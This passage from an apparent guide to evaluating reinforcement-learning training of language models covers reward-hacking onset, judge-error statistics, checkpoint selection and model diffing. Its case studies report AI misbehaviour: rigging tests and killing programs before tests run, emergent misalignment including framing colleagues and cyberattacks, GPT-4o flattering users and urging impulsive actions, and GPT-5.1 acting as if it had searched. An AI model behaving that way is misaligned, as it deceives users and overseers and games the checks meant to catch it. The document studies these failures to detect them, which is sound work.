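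This method needs a program that can label each response as a hack or not, and no such program exists for a quality like concision. A correct solution also counts as a hack if it comes with a rigged test function, so the onset can come before any fall in the number of correct solutions. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when a run never reaches one half. For a single run, "no onset by step 400" is clearer, since hacking might have begun at step 401 or never.

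### A signal that needs no judge

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate when quality peaks from the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the evaluator puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and samples 10 responses to each of 300 prompts. The evaluator then calculates the average log-probability per token of each response twice, once with the rubric in the instructions and once with only the prompt. The *self-internalization gap* is

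Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric)

where ℓ_prompt is the log-probability without the rubric and ℓ_rubric the log-probability with it.

A response written with the rubric is usually less probable without it, so the gap is normally negative. Suppose the log-probability is −0.80 per token with the rubric and −1.10 without it. The gap is then −0.30, so each token is typically 26% less probable without the rubric. As the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it, the gap moves toward zero. If the policy instead learns tricks that only satisfy a lenient judge, the responses it writes without the rubric may not become more like those it writes with it, and the gap can stop closing or widen again.

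In the study's four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. This is limited evidence, because two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly even if they are barely related. The timing of the peak is a harder test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. With the cheaper training judge, the gap stopped closing partway through the run, but with the better judge it kept closing to the end, and the panel's score also peaked near the end.

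A hundred steps is about a fifth of a medical run, but the gap's peak was often closer than that to the peak in the panel's score. In medical runs with the cheaper judge, the two peaked at the same step for policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Across the three sizes, the panel's score was at most 0.13% below its peak when the checkpoint was chosen by the gap, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when it was chosen by the training judge's score.

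The researchers ruled out two other explanations for a closing gap. First, the responses written with the rubric could have got worse and come to resemble the ordinary ones. But in the two runs where this was most likely, the panel's score for those responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Second, responses could have become longer and full of predictable phrases. But responses grew more with the cheaper judge (to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, compared with 2.8 times with the better judge), and the gap stopped closing in those runs.

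The more serious limitation is that the comparison depends entirely on the rubric. If the rubric omits concision, responses written with it can be as bloated as those written without it, and the gap may keep closing as both get longer. In the medical run with the better judge, the gap kept closing through the last checkpoint, which by this measure was a reason to keep training, yet judges without the rubric usually preferred the untrained model. The self-internalization gap can therefore help to date when a policy stops learning what the rubric covers, but not when a quality outside the rubric starts to decline.

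### Tracking misaligned behavior across a run

The onset of reward hacking can also matter for behavior outside the training task. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied models that learned to hack rewards in coding environments taken from Anthropic's real training runs. According to the summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), the models also behaved badly in unrelated tests after discovering the hacks. In one version of the experiment, the models first trained on documents that described the hacks. This training alone did not raise the overall misalignment score, which suggests that the rise came during reinforcement learning.

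Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models and got a less consistent result. Their models usually learned to hack, for example by ending a program before its tests could run. Misalignment rose in some tests and barely changed in others. One of the most misaligned models, based on Olmo 3 7B, had an overall misalignment score of 12.8%, but scored 65% on a test called Frame Colleague and at most 5.5% on the other three tests they list. An evaluator who tracks only the average could miss a large change in one behavior.

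They tested every checkpoint for only one run. For the others, they picked a checkpoint just after hacking peaked, so those results can't show whether the misalignment began before the hacking, at the same time or later. On a similar question, Qi, Wright and colleagues report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) that the checkpoint from which they trained a reward-hacking model never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. This makes reward hacking a plausible cause of later attacks, but finding when the change happened would require testing checkpoints in between.

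A control run makes such measurements much easier to interpret. Golechha and colleagues trained the same models in the same way with the loopholes closed, and the 7B model still drifted slightly toward misalignment, which made it less clear how much of the increase in the other run was due to hacking. The choice of judge also affects the results. The original tests sometimes counted garbled text as misaligned, and reinforcement learning can garble a model's text, so a breakdown in writing could look like the onset of misalignment. The researchers replaced the judges with a stricter one that doesn't count confused or garbled answers.

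Hacking didn't always last. One 32B model learned to hack and later stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. An evaluator who records only the first time a threshold is crossed would miss the second episode, so measurement should continue until training ends.

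## Telling a real decline from noise

A score can fall between two checkpoints even though the policy is no worse, because the second batch of responses happened to be poor. It can also stay level while the policy gets worse, if the judge grades the new responses more leniently. Grading responses to more prompts reduces the first error but not the second.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

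The evaluator should grade both checkpoints on the same prompts and subtract one score from the other for each prompt. This removes the differences between easy and hard prompts, which have nothing to do with training. The 95% interval for the average change is

average difference ± 1.96 × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of prompts. With 300 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the 1–7 concision scale, this is ±0.17. If the evaluator had used 300 different prompts for each checkpoint, and each set of ratings also had a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval would be ±0.24. Matching the paired result would take about 600 prompts per checkpoint.

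An evaluator who samples four responses to each of 75 prompts should average the scores for each prompt and use n = 75 rather than 300, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

Win rates need larger samples. Suppose the trained model really wins 45% of comparisons, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50%. The number of comparisons needed is

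(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The human evaluation budgeted earlier had 300 pairs per checkpoint. It would detect a win rate of 45% only about 41% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the win rate would have to fall to 42%, or to about 31% with only the 50 pairs that clinicians checked in detail.

Very small samples also need more careful methods. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recalculating a result on many random resamples of the data. With 20 test items, the 95% intervals from a common version of the bootstrap contained the true difference only 88% of the time. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

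### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a judge marks each response as good or bad, the evaluator can estimate its error rates from a set of responses that people have also marked. Sensitivity is the share of good responses the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad responses it rejects. Then

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the earlier formula for a judge's score, solved for true quality. Suppose the judge accepts 72% of responses and has a sensitivity of 0.95. The true rate is then 65% if its specificity is 0.70, but 49% if its specificity is 0.50.

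The correction adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the error in estimating sensitivity and specificity. With 1,000 judged responses and 100 human labels of each kind, the interval is roughly ±8 points in the first case and ±14 in the second. Having people mark 200 random responses instead would give about ±7 in either case. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' responses. None was accurate enough there to beat using the human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

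The more serious problem is that the correction assumes constant error rates, which optimization can change. Suppose training lowers the judge's specificity from 0.70 to 0.50 while the true rate falls from 65% to 49%. The judge accepts 72% of responses both before and after training, so a correction fitted on the starting policy gives 65% each time, and the evaluator would report no decline despite the 16-point drop.

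In Zhou's experiment, a model judged its own math answers. Before training, it accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. Correcting its 71.6% pass rate for these errors gives an estimated accuracy of 21%, which matches the true accuracy. The pass rate later rose to 93.8%, and the same correction gives 92%, although accuracy hadn't improved. Using the error rates from before training therefore inflates a false gain of 22 points to 71.

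Fresh human labels at later checkpoints remove this bias, but the estimate is still unreliable if the judge can barely tell good answers from bad ones. By the end of one of Zhou's runs, the judge accepted right answers only 5.9 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The correction divides by this gap, so an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of 17 points in the estimate. At that stage, the human labels are more useful on their own.

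*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when one set of judge error rates is used to correct two models' scores. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Raw scores from two judges put it 12 to 13 points behind, and the shared correction put it 22 or 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. On math questions, the judges' reliability differed so little between the two models that the difference could be due to chance. The shared correction still produced statistically significant differences of 6 and 9 points between models that were practically tied. So a small labeled sample that shows no change in the judge's reliability doesn't make it safe to reuse an old correction.

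### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The correction in the section on human evaluation was its simplest form. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. However, its precision depends on how often people and the judge disagree. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight λ, chosen from the data:

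estimate = people on the sample + λ × (judge on all prompts − judge on the sample)

In the invented example, people compared 300 of the 1,000 pairs and preferred the last checkpoint in 44% of them. The judge preferred it in 65% of those 300 pairs and in 67% of all 1,000. Suppose people and the judge disagreed on 31% of the 300. The human ratings alone give an estimate of 44% ± 5.6. Adding the judge's full correction of 2 points, the difference between its two rates, gives 46% ± 5.8, which is slightly less precise despite the 1,000 judge verdicts. Giving the correction its best weight, about 0.46, gives 45% ± 5.2.

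Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels such a combination is worth:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where n is the number of human labels, N the number of judge labels and ρ the correlation between them. In the example ρ² is 0.19, so the 300 human labels are worth about 347. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half, and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using.

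Judges of general chat responses may fall below that. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between models. If people and the judge each chose each side half the time, ρ² would be 0.13, and even an unlimited number of GPT-5.2's judgments would add only about 16% to the value of the human labels.

A judge's scores still need correction even when they agree closely with people's. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge favored long responses, and new instructions made responses better and shorter. The judge's agreement with people was high (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it scored the two versions as tied. With 15 human labels per version, PPI estimated an improvement of 1.43 points out of 25, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true improvement was 1.5. After training on a composite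 reward, the judge would probably make the opposite mistake, scoring the versions as tied when responses had become longer and worse.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, but that is far too few to detect a small decline. With 1,000 judge labels and a ρ² of 0.4, 30 human labels give the same precision as 49 would without the judge, and the interval for the change in concision would still be about ±0.42. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label. An evaluator who requests more labels wherever the scores look suspicious needs one of the newer methods that allow for this.

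### Many qualities at many checkpoints

Ten qualities measured at 30 checkpoints make 300 comparisons with the starting policy. Even if training changed nothing, about 15 of these would appear significant at the usual 5% level.

Holm's procedure is a simple way to limit false alarms when testing several qualities. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose five qualities have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. The limits are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first two count as declines, although four are below 0.05. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study that tries to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy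 will exploit, uses this procedure for its five tests.

Correcting for all 300 comparisons would make real declines hard to detect. It is better to choose a few main comparisons before training, such as concision and factual accuracy at the last checkpoint, and treat the other results as leads to check on fresh prompts.

The stopping rule in the previous section has a similar weakness. It ends training if the gold score is more than 0.02 below its highest earlier value at two evaluations in a row. Suppose quality is not changing and each score has a standard error of 0.008. By the thirtieth evaluation, the highest earlier score will be about 0.016 too high by luck, so a score just 0.004 below the true level counts as a drop. That happens about 30% of the time, and it happens twice in a row about 10% of the time. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error and makes a false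 alarm very unlikely.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score, that score is also likely to be inflated by luck. In the *Autorubric* run, the researchers graded responses to 81 validation prompts every five steps. The average rubric score was 0.756 before training, peaked at 0.795 at step 25, and fell to 0.629 by step 45. They chose step 25 because it had the highest score and reported its gain of 0.039 on the same 81 prompts, with a p-value of 0.032.

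That p-value would be appropriate if they had chosen step 25 in advance. But they compared nine checkpoints with the starting policy, and multiplying the p-value by nine to correct for this gives 0.29. That correction is too strict, since neighboring checkpoints are similar and all those from step 15 to step 35 scored above the start. Still, judging by the spread of the scores, the highest-scoring of nine equally good checkpoints would have looked about 0.018 better than it was.

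The researchers acknowledge the problem. They generated fresh responses and had a different model grade them. The gain shrank to 0.023 (p = 0.243), and the number of perfect scores rose only from 25 to 26, whereas it had originally risen from 21 to 30. Because both the responses and the judge changed, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to luck.

The evidence for the later fall is much stronger than for the gain at step 25. The fall left the score 0.127 below its starting value, while the interval for the gain was about ±0.033. Even if the differences between prompts were twice as variable by the end, the interval would be only ±0.065. The average score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass through the data to 0.698 in the fifth, so in this run a developer could have seen the decline on the training chart.

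An evaluator can avoid the selection problem by using half the prompts to choose a checkpoint and the other half to measure the score they report. The same method applies to declines, because the largest drop on a chart is also likely to be exaggerated.

### Variation between training seeds

Showing that a training method usually makes models worse takes several runs with different random seeds, because a large set of prompts can only show that one checkpoint is worse than another. Suppose concision falls by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 points in three runs, each measured to within 0.17. Each decline is clear, but the standard deviation between runs is 0.3, and with only three runs the 95% interval for the average decline is 0.6 ± 0.75, which includes zero. With five runs and the same average and standard deviation, it would be 0.6 ± 0.37.

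Repeated runs of the same experiment can give very different results. In one experiment, Wang trained a policy against the same judge with four seeds. By Wang's measure, the judge was half fooled at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three of the runs, and not within 150 steps in the fourth. When Wang instead rewarded the smaller policy for correct answers, its accuracy fell by 0.8 points in one run and rose by 5.2 in the other. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* calculates its intervals by resampling whole runs, which is right for claims about a training method.

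### Unfair comparisons

Even a precise comparison is misleading if the two models were tested under different conditions. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many reported gains from such training are partly due to these differences. The same differences can also hide a decline.

The first problem is an unequal number of attempts. A model that solves a problem on 30% of attempts has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight, so giving the trained model eight attempts and the starting model one can make a worse model look better. Tu and colleagues retested published models with the same prompts and answer checker, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. These are the results, in percent, on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition:

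| Model | Reported | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Open-RS3's starting model scored 31.2 in the same retest, so Open-RS3's gain on this test disappeared. DeepScaleR started from the same model and kept a gain of about seven points. The differences also reflect prompts, dataset versions and chance. The test has only 30 problems, and Tu and colleagues estimate that seeds and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points. They list 14 comparisons on several math benchmarks, and the reproduced score was lower in eight and higher in six.

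Sampling settings affect the measured change even when the number of attempts is equal. Wang tested two policies after 50 steps of training against a judge. With random sampling, their accuracy had risen by 13 and 23 points. When they always chose the most likely next token, the gains were only 0.4 and 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the policies give the answers that were already most likely more often. The evaluator should use the settings that users will get.

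Another problem is that a trained model may answer questions it used to decline. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. After training, it answers all 1,000 and gets 340 right. Its accuracy over all 1,000 questions rises from 30% to 34%, but its wrong answers more than double, from 300 to 660. Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. On questions both models answered, R1 was also more accurate (34.6% versus 27.5%) and better calibrated, so it was a real improvement as well as answering more often.

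For models based on Qwen2.5-32B, the number of unanswered questions fell from 2,492 to 63, while accuracy on the questions both models answered stayed at about 17%. Reinforcement learning probably wasn't the main cause of the drop in unanswered questions, because a model trained only to imitate R1's answers left just 76 unanswered. An evaluator should report the number of unanswered questions and compare accuracy on those that both checkpoints answered.

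The last problem is contamination, where test questions appeared in a model's training data. A model may then recall answers even if its ability to solve new problems has declined. To test for this, Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem and checked whether they still reached the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so on 58% of problems from MATH-500, an older benchmark, and on none from the 2025 AIME. The AIME's greater difficulty weakens this evidence, since the model solved only 6.6% of those problems when it saw them in full. Still, the result is a good reason to include new prompts in any evaluation.

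### When finding no decline is informative

A test that finds no significant decline may have been too small. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a model sorted support tickets using eight sets of instructions. Tests with 20 tickets identified the worst set as inferior 3% of the time, and tests with 80 tickets did so 97% of the time.

An evaluator who reports no decline should state the smallest decline the test would probably have detected. For paired ratings, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 2.8 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of prompts. With 300 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.5, this is about 0.24 points.

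Developers then have to compare the result with the tolerance they set before training. Suppose the health developer can accept a drop of 0.5 points in concision, and the measured change is −0.10. With 300 prompts, the interval runs from −0.27 to +0.07, so an unacceptable decline is very unlikely. With 20 prompts, it runs from about −0.80 to +0.60, and the developer doesn't know whether the decline is acceptable. A useful report would read: "Rated concision changed by −0.10 points (95% interval −0.27 to +0.07; 300 prompts, one training run). The test had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.24."

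## Finding declines nobody thought to measure

An evaluator can measure concision precisely and still miss a decline in a quality they hadn't planned to measure. To find such declines, the evaluator has to compare early and late responses without deciding in advance what to look for, read many of them, and keep monitoring after release. OpenAI has published accounts of two changes that its evaluations failed to stop. In one case nobody was measuring the change, and in the other testers had doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics.

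### The creature metaphors

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company noticed this and found the cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

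With GPT-5.4 the habit became much more noticeable, and OpenAI investigated again:

1. Staff looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response elsewhere.
2. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality favored the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.
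3. They tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the instructions.

OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other settings. Developers often train a later model to imitate an earlier model's responses, which can reinforce a habit like this one. GPT-5.5's training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would have tested this explanation more directly.

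OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

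No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had spiked. Like a single warm closing line in the CHERRL runs, one goblin in one answer looks harmless. A word count would have worked only with a very large sample. Suppose "goblin" appeared in 1 of every 10,000 responses before the change and 2.75 afterward. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, an evaluator would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 96,000

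responses from each model, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Sampling each setting separately makes this much easier. If two-thirds of the mentions came from the Nerdy personality both before and after, about 3,600 Nerdy responses from each model would be enough.

### Counting words and structure

The easiest open-ended search is to count everything a program can count. The evaluator takes responses to the same prompts from the starting policy and a late checkpoint, then calculates how often each word, short phrase and opening line appears in each set. The evaluator also measures length and counts headings, tables, lists and closing questions. Sorting the results by the size of the change puts the most likely habits at the top.

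*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and recommends comparing word frequencies with a matched baseline. Using the same prompts for both sets of responses matters because a response about folklore has good reason to mention goblins. Some tics, such as generic reassurance that ignores what the user said, also have to be found by reading the responses.

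People with different tastes can disagree about whether a model's new habit is a decline. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) links the overuse of words like "delve" to training on human feedback, and suggests that the people who gave the feedback liked words that many users dislike. Its procedure for finding overused words catches many of the most extreme cases, but a person still has to check them.

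With verifiable rewards, wording can drift even if nobody prefers the result. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) points out that a reward for correct final answers puts no pressure on the wording of the reasoning, so a model can develop its own vocabulary and constructions that people struggle to read. Words in the reasoning are therefore worth counting separately.

Testing 20,000 words at the usual 5% level would produce about 1,000 false alarms if nothing had changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits this search because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, and a few false alarms take little work to check.

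### Having a model propose differences

A language model that reads samples of earlier and later explanations can suggest that the explanations have become condescending or evasive, which word counts can't show. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), GPT-3 read five texts from each of two sets and proposed differences, and a second model checked each proposal on a larger sample. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) generated 60 proposals for each pair of sets and kept only those with a p-value of at most 0.001.

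Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, adapted the idea to compare a model before and after a change:

1. They sort prompts into groups of related ones, and both versions of the model answer all of them.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes one way the versions differ.
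3. Another model receives that description and responses to other prompts from the group, without knowing which version wrote them. It scores each from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the description of one version or the other.
4. The description passes if the scores separate the two versions better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

As a test, they secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one description identified the persona. This was an easy case, because a persona can affect almost every response.

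They also tested models with narrower changes, including a version of Llama 3 8B in which they had edited ten facts. A yes-or-no personality benchmark showed almost no change, but the search found that the edited model often drifted into politics involving Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts was about Albania's capital.

The choice of prompts mattered a lot for a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, no description passed. With 50 groups of prompts that asked for completions about people and other entities, an average of 10 descriptions passed. These showed that the model's answers had become vaguer and less accurate. An evaluator should therefore use prompts from every kind of task the model will do.

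Generating and testing a description cost about 9 cents, so doing this for all 200 prompt groups cost about $18. But a description can pass the test when only part of it is true. If responses have become longer, the description "longer, vaguer and less honest" may pass on length alone. The evaluator should split such descriptions and test each part on fresh responses.

### How well the searches work

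An alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The evaluator runs both sets of responses through the same "reader" model and compares how often each feature appears. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found larger differences this way than by asking a language model to propose them, and the language model cost two to eight times as much. On two collections with known differences, the top features scored 0.75 and 0.8 for similarity to the right answer, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related.

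Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model version and found the two approaches about equally accurate. They generated descriptions from 1,000 real user prompts and tested them on 500 others, recording how often a description applied and, when it did, how often it identified the right model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, one description of harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts but was right every time. A single overall score would have made this rare but serious change look minor.

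Only the language-model method detected that this model's average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, though counting tokens would also have shown this. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its users were women, because that assumption didn't appear in its responses to the chosen prompts.

Comparing the models' probabilities may reveal changes that rarely appear in responses. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text and subtracts one model's score for each possible next token from the other's. It records the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts which of them recur most often across the text. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may favor "cake" even in unrelated text. On models with deliberately added biases, one pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases.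 The method needs access to the token scores, and it is better suited to finding a new topic than a loss of concision, which has no characteristic word.

Even when a description of how a model changed during training sounds useful, it often isn't. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared responses from early and late in a model's training on the board game Diplomacy. Three experts rated whether descriptions of the differences were worth exploring. Language models then tried to tell early excerpts from late ones, with and without each description.

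| Source of the descriptions | Rated helpful | Significantly improved the guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of related features | 85% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 |

The test put the summaries at a disadvantage because they often described strategy over a whole game, while the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. Still, experts' enthusiasm poorly predicted which descriptions would pass.

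The same search found that the model had learned to send duplicate messages in a game where the reward included 0.02 for each message sent at certain stages. The habit spread much as the goblins had, and the model began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, where they earned nothing.

### False patterns and harmless differences

Language models may be especially prone to seeing patterns that aren't there. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models and about 100 people 26 statements about one community and 13 about another, with the same proportion of good behavior in both. Most of the models preferred a teammate from the community with more statements, and more strongly than people did. This may not be a mistake, since more evidence of good behavior can justify slightly more confidence. But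 the models also tended to see stronger causal links than people did between events that might have been unrelated. A model looking for the effects of training could make the same error.

A good check is to run the whole search on two sets of responses from the same checkpoint. Any difference it finds must be a false positive. If it finds six, about six of the findings from the real comparison may be false too.

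Real differences can also be unimportant. Kempf and colleagues found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of responses, up from 0.7% in the stable version, a change some users would welcome. In Pope's experiment, editing only ten facts produced an average of 41 validated descriptions from 135 prompt groups, and many of the descriptions overlapped. Someone has to merge the duplicates, decide which changes users would mind, and add the affected qualities to the list to measure.

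### Reading responses

Reading can also test for a change that nobody has specified in advance. After studying some labeled examples, a reader sees 50 new pairs, each with one response from an early checkpoint and one from a late checkpoint, and guesses which is later. Guessing at random gives 32 or more correct answers only about 3% of the time. A reader who scores that high has probably noticed a difference, and can then try to describe it for a larger test.

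Evaluators can also find features that are likely to spread by comparing the responses that score highest on each component of the reward with a random sample. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates a similar search. From 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six features that a policy might exploit, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Evaluators can then count such features in responses from later checkpoints.

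### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review.

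The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can make a composite reward favor flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.1 lower on the main signal and 0.3 higher on user ratings. Flattery lowers the total reward by 0.02 when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but raises it by 0.02 when they are 0.7 and 0.3.

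Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in a live A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its launch evaluations measured it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

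The live A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because flattery could raise both the test results and the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and the new reward came from the same kind of data.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.

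OpenAI recognized the sycophancy within days of release because it was obvious in individual conversations, while the creature metaphors took months to trace because they mattered mainly in aggregate. Routine word counts could have exposed the metaphors earlier. People had already sensed a problem with GPT-4o, but OpenAI misjudged how to weigh their doubts against the metrics.

Testers can try to measure what makes them uneasy about a model, since blocking a release whenever somebody has a doubt would be impractical. The testers could have picked out the conversations that felt wrong, compared them with the previous model's responses, and checked whether the difference they described also appeared on several hundred new prompts. Some of those prompts would have needed to come from people seeking approval for bad ideas, since flattery might not show up in answers to math questions.

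### Before and after release

A developer can also look for new problems by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit then searches these responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.

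The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This behavior was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer ones. Assuming that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times, the researchers calculated that about 700,000 conversations would reveal new failures as rare as 3 in 100,000. The audit would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

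Forecasts of how often a problem will occur can also be far off. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. It is therefore still worth looking for a problem after release, even if its predicted rate is low.

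The simulation generates only one response per conversation, so it doesn't show how users react. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then check whether the assistant caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. In one, the assistant ended eight consecutive replies with the same kind of offer instead of doing the obvious next step. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows.

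This search could easily miss sycophancy, because flattery often improves a user's mood. Developers should also audit a random sample of conversations, including those where the user seems happy, and keep counting the words in live responses separately for each setting.

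## Tracing a decline to its cause and acting on it

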